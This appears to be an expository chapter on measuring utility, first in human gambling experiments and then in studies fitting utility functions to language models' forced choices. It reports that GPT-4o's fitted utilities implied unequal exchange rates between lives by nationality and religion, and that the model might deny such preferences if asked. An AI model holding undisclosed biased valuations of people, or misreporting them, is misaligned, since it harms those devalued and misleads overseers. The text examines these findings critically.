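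This shows that DOSE quickly extracts most of the information in the full set of answers. It doesn't show that the estimates are correct, because the estimates from all 140 answers use the same model. If people weight probabilities, for example, both sets of estimates could be wrong in the same way. Researchers can later fit a different model to the recorded answers, although DOSE will not have chosen the best questions for that model. As with bisection, an agent might get better offers later by giving false answers now, but Chapman and colleagues consider this a minor concern in practice.

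### Fit, prediction and the axioms

A model's *fit* is how well it reproduces the answers that we used to estimate its parameters. In Chapman and colleagues' survey of 2,000 Americans, the main model predicted 88 per cent of choices correctly. A rival model, in which people measured gains and losses from the sum they had received at the start, predicted only 48 per cent. This is good evidence against the rival, but a high figure on its own is weaker evidence for a model. Suppose an agent answers at random when we offer it ten different sums, each against the coin toss for $100. If we let each sum have its own utility, we can fit all ten answers perfectly. But if we asked the same questions again, we would expect to predict only half of the answers correctly.

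*Held-out accuracy* avoids this problem. We estimate the parameters from some of the answers, then count how many of the others the model predicts correctly. The score still depends on how close in utility the options in each question are. If Ruth's utility for $30 is 0.55 and β is 10, even someone who knew both figures could predict her choice between $30 and the coin toss only 62 per cent of the time, but could predict her choice between $30 and a 5 per cent chance of $100 more than 99 per cent of the time. We can therefore judge a score only by comparing it with that of a simpler rule, such as choosing the higher average payment, and with how often the agent repeats its own answers.

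High accuracy doesn't show that an agent satisfies the axioms. Suppose Ruth violates independence as before, by reliably taking $30 over the coin toss but switching to the $100 gamble when a second coin halves both chances. If these are 2 of 40 questions, a model could still predict 39 answers correctly. To detect the violation, we have to compare those two choices.

But noise can also cause inconsistent pairs, so counting them isn't enough to test independence. Suppose Ruth's underlying preferences satisfy independence and her choices follow the logit. The second coin halves the difference in expected utility from 0.05 to 0.025, so the probability that she takes the safer option falls from 62 to 56 per cent. If we ask each question once, her two answers will be inconsistent 48 per cent of the time. The logit can't explain a reversal of her usual choice, such as taking the $30 in 62 per cent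 of repetitions of the first question but the safer option in only 40 per cent of repetitions of the second. We need to repeat both questions often enough to distinguish such a reversal from chance.

Some tests that seem to check an agent's rationality actually check the assumed model of noise in its choices. Buchanan and Foster check six conditions separately from estimating risk aversion. One of these, the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires that adding a third option not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. The logit model implies this condition, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't. If a third option changes the odds from 60:40 to 70:30, the agent may still rank the first two options in the same order. In that case, the change violates the logit model but not the axioms.

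An agent can also satisfy all the axioms and still be hard to predict. Suppose someone needs exactly $50 for a train ticket and has no other use for money. Their utility is 0 for any sum below $50 and 1 for any sum of $50 or more. They maximise expected utility, but they are indifferent between $50 and $100, which no power function can represent. A researcher who fitted a power function might blame the poor fit on noise in the person's choices, when the cause was the assumed shape of the curve.

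## What happens when people's utilities are measured

The first researchers to measure utility with real gambles followed Friedman and Savage's suggestion to fit a curve to some of a person's choices and use it to predict others. In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951), Mosteller and Nogee reported the results for ten Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard.

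### Poker dice

The players met in small groups over about four months. According to Moscati, the experimenters would show them a poker hand, such as a pair of sixes, and name a prize. A player could refuse the bet or roll five dice to try to beat the hand. Players who beat it won the prize, and those who failed lost 5 cents. The players knew the odds.

The same player would sometimes accept a bet and sometimes refuse it. Mosteller and Nogee therefore treated a player as indifferent to a bet that they accepted half the time. They gave no change in money a utility of 0 and the loss of 5 cents a utility of −1. If a player is indifferent when the prize is x and the chance of winning is p, then

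p u(x) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(x) = (1 − p)/p

For example, if the dice beat a hand one time in six, the prize that makes a person indifferent to betting has a utility of 5. For someone who valued every cent equally, that prize would be 25 cents. Using seven hands of different strengths, the experimenters found the sums with utilities from 0.5 to 101. They obtained utility curves for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The other students tended to be averse to risk, while the guardsmen tended to seek it.

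The players then faced bets on two hands at once, with one prize for beating only the weaker hand and another for beating both. Mosteller and Nogee used each player's curve to predict whether the player would accept each bet. They admitted that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", but thought the general direction was correct. They concluded that measuring utility was feasible, and that it was "not unreasonable" to suppose people maximise its expected value.

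Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, found this evidence hard to assess because the earlier paper didn't specify exactly what was predicted. When players chose between two gambles, their utility curves predicted the choice only slightly better than the average payments did. Most of the other choices were between a gamble and not playing, so a player who enjoyed gambling would have seemed less averse to risk.

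The calculation also relied on players taking the stated odds at face value. Suppose a player is indifferent to the one-in-six bet when the prize is 30 cents. This could mean that 30 cents has a utility of 5, which makes the player slightly risk-averse. The same indifference could also arise if the player values every cent equally but treats the chance as one in seven, because 30 × 1/7 = 5 × 6/7.

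### Dice with nonsense syllables

Davidson and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by using a single event that people treated as an even chance. An ordinary coin was unsuitable because people in pilot sessions often preferred to have the better prize on heads. So they had dice made with the syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three. People didn't care which syllable carried the better prize, so the dice passed Ramsey's test.

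Nineteen Stanford students took part, with $2 each to gamble. The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and a utility of 1 to winning 6 cents. They then looked for a loss, c, that made a bet paying 6 cents or c as good as losing 4 cents for certain. This means 1 + u(c) = −2, so c has a utility of −3. The next questions used c to find a gain with a utility of 3, and so on. Amounts were in whole cents, so each answer was a range between the two sums where the student's choice switched.

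| | Utility −5 | Utility −3 | Utility 3 | Utility 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who values every cent equally | −24¢ | −14¢ | 16¢ | 26¢ |
| Subject 1 | −18 to −15¢ | −11 to −10¢ | 11 to 12¢ | 14 to 18¢ |
| Subject 8 | −25 to −21¢ | −14 to −13¢ | 14 to 17¢ | 23 to 28¢ |
| Subject 9 | −35 to −29¢ | −12 to −11¢ | 16 to 18¢ | 43 to 50¢ |

Finding these sums doesn't test the theory, since almost any answers would produce a curve. Further choices tested it. For example, 6 cents had utility 1 and losing 4 cents had utility −1, so a bet between winning 6 cents and the loss with utility −5 should be as good as a bet between losing 4 cents and the loss with utility −3, because 1 − 5 = −1 − 3. Fifteen of the nineteen students passed all such checks. Two of the others disliked gambling with their pay, and the other two were tense and said they were choosing without any system.

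The curves also didn't just reflect average payments. Only 20 of the 60 ranges for the fifteen students included the sum that someone who valued every cent equally would have given. When eight students came back days or weeks later, 26 of their 32 new ranges overlapped with the old ones, and 14 were identical. Four of the six that didn't overlap came from one student, who had some difficulty with English.

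Davidson and colleagues concluded only that utility can be measured "for some individuals and under appropriate circumstances". Even this needs some qualification, because many ranges were wide enough to make a pass fairly easy. For a third of the students, the experimenters had also first used one of the checks to adjust c for a liking or dislike of gambling, so that check was no longer an independent test for those students.

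They also measured how seven students treated an event with a true probability of 0.25. Five gave consistent answers, and the midpoints of their ranges averaged 0.21. The sample was too small to establish much, but the result supported the decision not to assume that people treat events as having their true probabilities.

### Predicting new choices

A later experiment compared the predictions of fitted utilities with those of a simpler rule, that people pick the bet with the higher average payment. In *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Suppes and Walsh (1959) asked eight sailors to choose between even-chance bets built from seven sums, ranging from a loss of 39 cents to a gain of 42 cents. They fitted a utility curve to each sailor's choices, then used it to predict 70 new choices involving other sums.

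| Prediction rule | Right | Wrong | Tie between the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted utility | 306 | 222 | 32 |
| Average payment | 257 | 191 | 112 |

Excluding ties, the fitted utilities predicted 58 per cent of choices correctly, and the average payments predicted 57 per cent. Suppes and Walsh reported a statistically significant advantage for utility, but noted that it came mainly from one sailor. Where the two rules disagreed about that sailor's choices, utility did better 35 times and worse 8 times. Another sailor's curve was a straight line, so the two rules always agreed. For the other six, utility did better 97 times and worse 114 times.

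The low accuracy was partly to be expected, because the bets in each pair had similar average payments. For most of the sailors, no curve fitted their original choices exactly, so Suppes and Walsh also measured how much inconsistency they had to allow for. When the difference in utility between two bets was too large for that inconsistency to explain a wrong prediction, 128 of the 181 predictions (71 per cent) were right. But the method made hardly any such predictions for four of the eight sailors.

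The result shows that measuring the sailors' individual utility curves added little to predictions of their next choices. It doesn't show that they violated the axioms, because maximising average payment is the same as maximising expected utility with a straight-line utility curve. The fitting may be part of the reason the curves added so little, since many curves fitted each sailor's answers equally well and the researchers usually had to use the first one their computer found.

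### Allais's pattern

Savage's first answers to Allais's problem fitted no utility function, and most people answer similar questions in the same way. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 72 people to imagine these choices, with prizes in Israeli pounds:

- 2,400 for certain, or a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, a 66 per cent chance of 2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing.
- A 34 per cent chance of 2,400, or a 33 per cent chance of 2,500, with nothing otherwise.

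In the first choice, 82 per cent took the certain 2,400. In the second, 83 per cent took the chance of 2,500. If the utility of receiving nothing is 0, the first answer requires 0.34u(2,400) to be more than 0.33u(2,500), and the second requires it to be less.

Mistakes by people whose real preferences satisfy independence could explain some of the inconsistent answers, but they could explain the whole pattern only if some people chose against their real preferences more than half the time. If everyone takes the option they really prefer at least half the time, at most 34 per cent can really prefer the safer option in the second choice, because only 17 per cent took it. Under expected utility theory, the same people prefer the safer option in the first choice. Even if all of them took it there, and half of everyone else took it by mistake, the total would be 34 + 33 = 67 per cent. The actual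 figure was 82 per cent.

Another defence is that the outcomes leave out regret at having refused a certain prize. This becomes testable if we assume that the regret lowers utility by a fixed amount. In Allais's original problem, let $2.5 million have a utility of 1, $500,000 a utility of 0.9, nothing a utility of 0, and nothing with regret a utility of −0.2. The certain $500,000 then has a higher utility than the first gamble, whose expected utility is 0.10 + 0.89 × 0.9 − 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.899. In the second choice, the 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million still has the higher expected utility, at 0.1 against 0.099.

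Regret should then lower this person's utility by the same amount in other choices. They should give up a certain $500,000 for a chance of winning $2.5 million only if that chance is above 91.7 per cent, instead of the 90 per cent that their other utilities imply. If we had to choose a new amount for each question, the explanation would fit any answers and so predict nothing.

Probability weighting can explain the pattern without changing the outcomes. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 theory, the average weights for gains are about 0.19 for a 10 per cent chance, 0.20 for an 11 per cent chance and 0.91 for a 99 per cent chance. The last weight matters most, because going from 99 per cent to certainty adds 0.09 to the weight, nine times the increase in probability, which makes the 1 per cent risk of nothing look large. With these weights, any utility for $500,000 between 0.68 and 0.95 fits both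 usual answers to Allais's problem.

If we accept this explanation, we give up the claim that people choose as if maximising expected utility, at least near certainty. We replace it with a different as-if claim, which we can test by checking whether the same weights fit a person's other choices. Fishburn (1988), in *Expected Utility*, treated it as known that reasonable people often violate the standard theory's assumptions, and described several generalisations that allow for the more common violations.

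### Small gambles and large ones

Allais's pattern involves two choices that contradict each other. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin showed that even choices that satisfy every axiom can have absurd implications if we assume that people care about their total wealth.

Suppose Ruth turns down a bet with an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100. This seems sensible, and she might well do the same if she were somewhat richer or poorer. Assume she would turn the bet down at any level of wealth, and that an extra dollar is never worth more to her than the one before.

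Her refusal means that the next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 did. The last $100 can account for at most 100/110 of the utility of the last $110, because the dollars before it were worth at least as much each. So each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the previous $110. If the last $110 she acquired has a utility of 1, then all the money she could ever win is worth at most

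10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … = 10

Losses grow in the same way. The first $110 she loses costs her 1, the second at least 1.1, the third at least 1.21, and so on. Losing $880 costs her at least

1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷ = 11.4

So Ruth would have to refuse an even chance of losing $880 or winning *any* amount, even a billion dollars.

Ruth would have to refuse some very favourable large gambles even if she turned down the small one only over a limited range of wealth, which may be more realistic than turning it down at every level. If she would refuse it at every level from $1,000 below her present wealth to $11,000 above it, she would have to refuse an even chance of losing $990 or winning $5 million.

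The usual reply is that people judge gambles by gains and losses rather than by total wealth. Someone for whom a dollar lost counts as much as two dollars gained will turn down the small gamble, because a loss of $100 counts as $200. But they will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $3,000. This pattern is called loss aversion, and it is central to Kahneman and Tversky's theory. Probability weighting helps less if people are still assumed to care about total wealth, because Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal proved similar results in 2008 for many other theories, including rank-dependent utility.

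Outcomes in von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can be either levels of wealth or changes in it, so utilities of changes can satisfy all the axioms, as the square-root agent's do. The experiments with cents make sense only if outcomes are changes. Subject 9 in the table above needed about 5.5 cents for each unit of utility between 6 and 17 cents, but about 15 cents for each unit above that. If these were utilities of total wealth, and marginal utility kept falling at the same rate, having one more dollar would make further money less than a hundredth as valuable.

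If we describe choices in terms of gains and losses, the as-if claim is testable only if we decide in advance which reference point people measure them from. Otherwise, we could describe almost any refusal as fear of a loss by choosing the reference point afterwards. We can also test whether we chose the right reference point. Chapman and colleagues did this in a survey and found evidence against the view that people measure gains and losses from the money they received at the start.

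### Two questions about the same gamble

The starting point may also depend on how the experimenter asks the question. In 1985, John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker compared certainty equivalents with probability equivalents by building each person's second question from their answer to the first. Suppose Ruth says that $40 for certain is as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing. In a later session, the experimenter asks what chance of $100 would be as good as $40 for certain. She should say 50 per cent. But Hershey and Schoemaker found that the two methods gave systematically different results. For gains, people seemed more averse to risk when they had to name a probability.

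Probability weighting explains why the two methods can disagree when each starts from fixed sums and probabilities, but it doesn't explain this result. If Ruth's weights and utilities make $40 as good as an even chance of $100, they should still do so when she answers the second question. Any theory that assigns a stable value to each option makes the same prediction, so the result challenges all such theories, not just the independence axiom.

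Hershey and Schoemaker suggested that people treat a sure sum as already theirs when it is part of the question. The gamble's prizes then look like a gain and a loss compared with that sum. Suppose someone values every dollar equally but counts losses double. When they are asked to price an even chance of $100 or nothing, they see only possible gains and say $50. When they are asked what chance p of $100, and otherwise nothing, is as good as a sure $50, they see a possible gain of $50 and a possible loss of $50 that feels like $100. They are indifferent when 50p = 100(1 − p), so they answer 67 per cent. An experimenter would conclude from the first answer that $50 has a utility of 0.5, and from the second that its utility is 0.67.

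This hypothesis also predicts that the gap will shrink if neither option is certain, because there is no sure sum to treat as one's own. Ordinary errors would also make people's second answers vary, but there would be no reason for the two methods to differ in a consistent direction.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, studied an even starker disagreement. They asked people to choose between pairs of bets like these:

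- A 99 per cent chance of winning $4, and otherwise a loss of $1.
- A 33 per cent chance of winning $16, and otherwise a loss of $2.

Both bets pay about $3.95 on average. People often chose the safer bet, but when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they set a higher price for the riskier one. Of the 173 people in the first experiment, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one.

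If the stated prices are certainty equivalents, no utility function fits these answers. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet but prices it at $3.50 and the riskier one at $5. They are then indifferent between each bet and its price, and they prefer $5 to $3.50, so by transitivity they should have chosen the riskier bet.

Random mistakes should also have produced many cases of the opposite pattern, in which people choose the riskier bet but price the safer one higher. But 144 of the 173 people never did this. Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, suspected that the effect came from poor incentives or some other flaw in the experiments. In their own 1979 experiment, which used real payments, people who chose the safer bet priced the riskier one higher about 70 per cent of the time. When people chose the riskier bet, they priced the safer one higher only about 13 per cent of the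 time.

Karni and Safra's explanation, that random payment distorts the prices stated by people who violate independence, could apply to Grether and Plott's experiment. It can't apply to the first of the 1971 experiments, because its bets were imaginary and no draw took place.

In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tried to separate intransitive preferences from misleading prices as causes of the reversals. They also asked people to choose between each bet and a fixed sum between the two stated prices. If someone priced the riskier bet at $5 but took $4 over it, the price was too high. They attributed only about a tenth of the reversals to intransitive preferences. The most common cause was overpricing of the riskier bet. One explanation is that having to answer in dollars draws attention to the $16 prize.

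This suggests a narrower as-if claim, which covers choices but not prices. The claim is still testable, because transitivity and independence restrict which choices can go together. But its defenders can't then use prices as evidence for the theory when the prices happen to agree with it.

### Comparing methods in the same people

Other studies have asked whether a person who seems cautious on one measure also seems cautious on the rest. In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017), Andreas Pedroni and colleagues used six methods to measure how willing 1,507 people were to take risks. The results differed between methods, both in how much risk people were willing to take and in who was more cautious than whom. When Tversky and Kahneman's theory was fitted to the choices, a person's estimated parameters also differed between methods.

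Pedroni and colleagues found that people used different strategies for different tasks. They suggested that people may construct their preferences while answering, instead of consulting preferences they already have. If so, the measured utility function depends partly on the questions asked.

But noisy measurements of the same thing also disagree. If people take the same test twice, the correlation between their two sets of scores measures the test's reliability. The expected correlation between scores on two different tests is the correlation between the traits they measure, multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.5 and measure exactly the same trait, their scores will correlate at only about 0.5. If they measure traits that correlate at 0.6, their scores will correlate at about 0.3.

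In a 2019 study of students at the California Institute of Technology, Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv measured attitudes to risk more than once and used the repeated measurements to correct for noise. The correction substantially raised the correlations between different measures. Some of the apparent disagreement between methods therefore comes from measurement error, and a study that uses each method only once will make people look less consistent than they are.

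Felix Holzmeister and Matthias Stefan compared four methods of measuring risk aversion in 2021. The estimates for a single person varied about as much as if the researchers had picked that person's answers at random from everyone's. Yet the participants were well aware that some of their choices were riskier than others, which is hard to explain if they were just making mistakes. They may have thought it reasonable to take more risk in one task than in another, which a single measure of risk aversion can't represent.

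The largest recent comparison is a 2025 meta-analysis by Alexandra Bagaïni and colleagues, which covers 358 measures and more than half a million respondents. People's answers to questions about their general willingness to take risks, or about how often they did risky things, were more stable over time than their choices in experimental tasks. Different measures also agreed poorly with each other. The low stability of choices in the tasks suggests that noise causes some of this disagreement, but we can't tell from poor agreement alone how much comes from noise and how much from preferences formed during questioning.

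To find out whether noise explains the disagreement between methods, researchers need to repeat each method with the same people. If the answers vary as much within a method as between methods, noise is enough to explain the disagreement. If each method gives stable answers but the methods disagree, people have either formed different preferences for different kinds of question or treated the tasks as different situations. Most of the curves for Davidson and colleagues' students changed little between sessions, which would be an example of stability within a method, but nobody measured the same students with poker dice.

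### How good an approximation has to be

Some defenders of expected utility theory accept these failures but think the theory is accurate enough for some purposes. Savage, for example, in a passage that Starmer quotes, called it a "crude and shallow" theory of behaviour that is nevertheless practical in "suitably limited domains".

The early experimenters knew that their domain was narrow. In 1957, the mathematician Duncan Luce and the statistician Howard Raiffa praised the experiment with nonsense syllables but doubted that its measurements would apply outside the laboratory. They still thought it worth finding out whether the axioms held under *any* conditions. In 1961, Suppes himself described such experiments as "entirely too fragile" to support the large claims that people sometimes made for utility theory. Moscati recounts that Suppes called for measurements of people making important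 decisions, and expected researchers in business and government to provide them soon. Instead, economists largely lost interest in measuring utility during the 1960s.

Practice may widen the range of choices in which people act as if maximising expected utility. When Becker, DeGroot and Marschak asked two Yale students for the lowest prices at which they would sell various gambles, the students' answers became more consistent with the theory as they gained experience. Two people are too few to show that this happens in general, but the idea is easy to test with more.

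If we limit the theory to some domain, it stays testable as long as we specify the domain before collecting the choices and say how accurate the predictions must be. If we exclude choices only after the theory has failed to predict them, no experiment can count against it. For instance, we could claim that for even-chance bets for less than 50 cents, fitted utilities will predict choices better than the bets' average payments do. The experiment with the eight sailors tested almost the same claim, and found little support for it except in one sailor's choices.

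## Utility functions fitted to the choices of language models

Language models, which are programs trained to continue text, are easier to question than human subjects. A researcher can ask one tens of thousands of questions, and can repeat any of them in a fresh conversation without the earlier answer. The outcomes can be anything a sentence can describe, because the researcher doesn't have to supply them. However, the model loses nothing by answering wrongly, the same drawback Savage saw in asking people what they *would* do.

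Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, questioned 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones in this way. They concluded that the larger models have coherent preferences, which a utility function describes well. Later tests have given less favourable results, partly because they measured different things.

### Forced choices in both orders

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes, including receiving a kayak, receiving $10, a 10 per cent fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. In each question, they described two outcomes as observations about the state of the world, asked the model which implied state it would prefer, and told it to answer with only "A" or "B". They generally asked each question ten times, with some randomness in the model's output, and presented each pair in both orders. They then averaged the results for the two orders. If a model picks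 the kayak 90 per cent of the time when it is option A and 70 per cent when it is option B, its preference for the kayak counts as 80 per cent.

A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about, so the researchers started with a random selection. They fitted Thurstone's model to the answers, which gave each outcome a mean utility and a variance. They then picked new pairs of outcomes whose estimated utilities were close and which had appeared in few questions, and refitted the model after each batch.

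One measure of coherence was how often a model's preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle, with the first preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Random answers would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, cycles occurred less than 1 per cent of the time. Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, also answered more decisively, and the utilities fitted to them predicted more of their choices that had not been used in the fitting.

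Mazeika and colleagues treated decisiveness as a sign that preferences were becoming complete. It is an imperfect sign, because a model that is indifferent between two options can also have complete preferences. A 50–50 split could mean indifference or a gap in the model's preferences, and we would need Savage's test to tell which.

In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities changed little when the researchers translated the questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long software logs. They checked this by correlating the utilities from different versions of the questions. But a high correlation is easier to get when the outcomes differ greatly in value, as a kayak and an asteroid do, than when their values are similar.

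Larger changes in wording can matter much more. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) tests four versions of questions about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and reports effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. All four were meant to measure the same disposition, and the paper concludes that none has a special claim to be neutral.

### Lotteries

A low rate of cycles shows only that a model ranks outcomes consistently. Distances on Thurstone's scale may not match those derived from choices among lotteries, so Mazeika and colleagues tested whether they do. They offered lotteries such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, fitted a utility to each lottery as if it were any other outcome, and compared that utility with the lottery's expected utility. For example, if $0 has a utility of −1 and $100 a utility of 0.6, the lottery's fitted utility should be −0.2.

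The average gap between the two numbers shrank as models became more capable, including when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election had about the same utility as the average over the individual candidates.

This is better evidence for expected utility theory than the absence of cycles, because a model could rank every sure outcome consistently and still violate the theory. But some of the improvement could come from less noisy answers. If a small model's answers are erratic, the estimates for its lotteries will be inaccurate even if its underlying preferences fit the theory. A small average gap can also hide a systematic violation such as Allais's pattern, just as high held-out accuracy can.

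### Exchange rates between lives

The most widely applicable use of these utilities is also the most delicate. Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of the same good, such as lives saved in a given country, and fitted a logarithmic curve to the resulting utilities:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Each country has its own a and b. To find how many American lives are as good as one Japanese life, we look for the number at which the two curves have the same height. If both curves have the same slope a, the answer is

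exp((b for Japan − b for the United States) / a)

For GPT-4o, the researchers calculated that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christians' lives. They noted that the model might deny having such preferences if asked directly.

An exchange rate doesn't depend on the units of the utility scale, but it is very sensitive to the slope. Consider two models, and suppose that the difference between any two utilities has a standard deviation of 1:

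| | Slope a | Difference in b | Picks one Japanese life over one American life | Picks ten American lives over one American life | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 1 | 2.3 | 99% | 99% | 10 |
| Second model | 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% | 59% | 10 |

The first model strongly favours Japanese lives. The second favours them only slightly, but it has the same exchange rate because it hardly responds to the number of lives. So a striking exchange rate may reflect a model's insensitivity to numbers more than its attitude to nationality. We can distinguish the two by looking at the slope.

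The researchers also assumed a logarithmic curve, which often fitted well, and excluded groups for which it didn't. The curve implies that going from 1 life saved to 10 adds as much utility as going from 100 to 1,000. If it also governs choices among lotteries, an even chance of saving 1,000 people or 1 person is only as good as saving about 32 for certain, so the model should prefer saving 40 for certain to taking the gamble. We could test this by offering the model that choice. If it took the gamble, the curve would still describe its ranking of sure outcomes but wouldn't be its von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function.

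The descriptions also leave out background, such as what kind of disaster threatened the people who could be saved. Because the question is about the "implied state of the world", the model's answer may depend on assumptions about that background. If those assumptions differ between countries, the exchange rate reflects them as well as the value placed on the lives.

The ranking also differs between studies. GPT-4o had ranked Christians below atheists, but in one set of utilities from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), saving 1,000 Christians ranks highest among the religious groups, at 2.49. The next group has 2.21. The gap of 0.28 would mean an exchange rate of 1.3 if the slope were 1, and about 16 if it were 0.1.

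### When the order changes the answer

Even the most capable models in Mazeika and colleagues' study sometimes picked the same letter whichever outcome it stood for. When they had no clear preference, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". The researchers interpreted this as a way of expressing indifference when the question forces a choice. In support, they showed that averaging over both orders of presenting the outcomes made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

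That result fits their interpretation, but it would also occur if the first position gave an option a fixed advantage. Suppose a model's preference for x over y is worth 1 on the logit scale, and being listed first is worth 3. The model picks x 98 per cent of the time when x comes first and 12 per cent of the time when it comes second. The average is 55 per cent, which looks like near-indifference, but without the effect of position the model would pick x 73 per cent of the time.

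We can recover the preference by averaging the log odds instead of the percentages. The log odds of picking x are 3 + 1 = 4 in one order and 1 − 3 = −2 in the other, and their average is 1. Buchanan and Foster used this correction in their study of twelve models. They asked each model to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, and to answer immediately with a single letter. For the seven open models, they read the log odds from each model's internal scores. For the other five, they estimated the odds from repeated answers.

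After the correction, every model favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. The transitivity test used sets of three portfolios in which the first two choices implied a third. Eleven of the models made the implied choice at least 95 per cent of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did so 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choice.

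Buchanan and Foster also offered each model two identical portfolios. A score of 1 meant that the model was equally likely to pick either letter, and a score of 0 meant that it always picked the same one. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1. A strong preference for one letter is harmless when the options are identical, since an indifferent agent has to pick something. It matters more when one option is slightly better, because the preference can then outweigh the difference in value.

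The models also responded to options that should have been irrelevant. When Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was clearly worse than the other two, the odds of a model choosing one of the original two over the other often changed. Scores for this test ranged from 0.92 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model down to 0.12 for Gemma 4. A single comparison would score 0.12 if the extra option changed the odds by a factor of about 15. As we saw when discussing noise, such changes violate the logit model but not necessarily von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

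### How cautious the models are

Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's aversion to risk, using the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a positive β means that the model is risk-averse. All twelve estimates were positive, ranging from 0.003 for the two Qwen 3 models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. To see how much this matters, compare a portfolio with a return of 4 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 with one that has a return of 10 per cent and a standard deviation of 30. An agent should take the safer portfolio if its β is above 0.0068. Ministral would therefore tend to pick the safer one, and Qwen the riskier one.

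To check the method, they trained a copy of Llama 3.1 to choose according to a β of 0.0045, then estimated β from questions they hadn't used in training. The estimate was 0.0046. So the method can recover a utility function of the assumed form when the model chooses by one. It can't show whether a model without this training is cautious because of its utilities or because of something like probability weighting, since the questions didn't state the probability of each return.

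The caution may also be specific to immediate answers about investments. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models ordinary gambles with stated probabilities. When the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning first, it almost always chose the option with the higher average payment. Its fitted utility function for money was nearly linear, and it showed little sign of probability weighting or loss aversion. Without reasoning, the models' choices often barely responded to the difference in average payment.

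Other results were less like those of an ideal investor. When asked to bet on red, the reasoning version of Qwen3 strongly preferred an urn in which half the balls were red to one with an unknown mixture. This choice would maximise expected utility if the model thought the second urn probably held fewer red balls, so to rule this out we would need to offer the same bet on the other colour too. The models also named lower prices for selling a mug or a notebook than for buying one, whereas people usually do the opposite.

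### Testing the axioms directly

Tak and colleagues also tested the four axioms one at a time, and found that models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering. To test completeness, they asked each question in both orders and counted a violation if the model chose a different outcome when the order changed. They also allowed the answer "Indifferent", so a model did not have to express indifference by always picking the same letter.

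To test continuity, the researchers had the models choose between $20 for certain and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10. They raised the chance of $30 from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points, and a model passed if it switched from the sure $20 to the gamble only once. To test independence, they mixed both options with the same third lottery and checked whether the model's preference reversed.

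In these last two tests, the model was told to maximise its monetary gain. This makes the tests easier to score but changes what they measure, because a model can follow the instruction by choosing the option with the highest average payment, whatever its attitude to risk. If the model fails, it hasn't applied that rule consistently. Passing shows that it can maximise expected value when told to, but this is weaker evidence about how it chooses without the instruction.

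The models' written reasoning shows that a single answer can be hard to interpret. When the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had to choose between $20 and $30, it wrote that an AI can't receive money and that it should therefore say "Indifferent", but it then chose the $30. In another example, it discussed interest rates at length before answering that it was indifferent between $100 today and $105 tomorrow.

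### Improving an outcome in steps

A utility function fitted to a fixed list doesn't show what the agent would choose if the items changed. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three better and three worse versions of each by strengthening or weakening one feature. They aimed to vary quality, such as from a poor generator to an excellent one, rather than number. They discarded any set of seven that another model, GPT-5.5, couldn't reliably put in the intended order, which left 100 sets.

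They then compared each version with the same 30 other outcomes, asking each question ten times in each order. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model picked each of the seven versions over one of the 30 outcomes. A curve passed if it never fell as the versions improved.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
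| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning improved the results of every GPT-5.4 model but worsened those of GLM-4.5. The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the medium-sized one in both conditions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 model, which doesn't reason, passed on 60 per cent of curves. Ajayi and colleagues concluded that coherence doesn't simply grow with capability.

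When GPT-5.4 compared two versions of the same outcome directly, it picked the better one 99 per cent of the time, even without reasoning. The failures occurred when it compared each version with something else, so they don't seem to come from disagreement about which versions are better.

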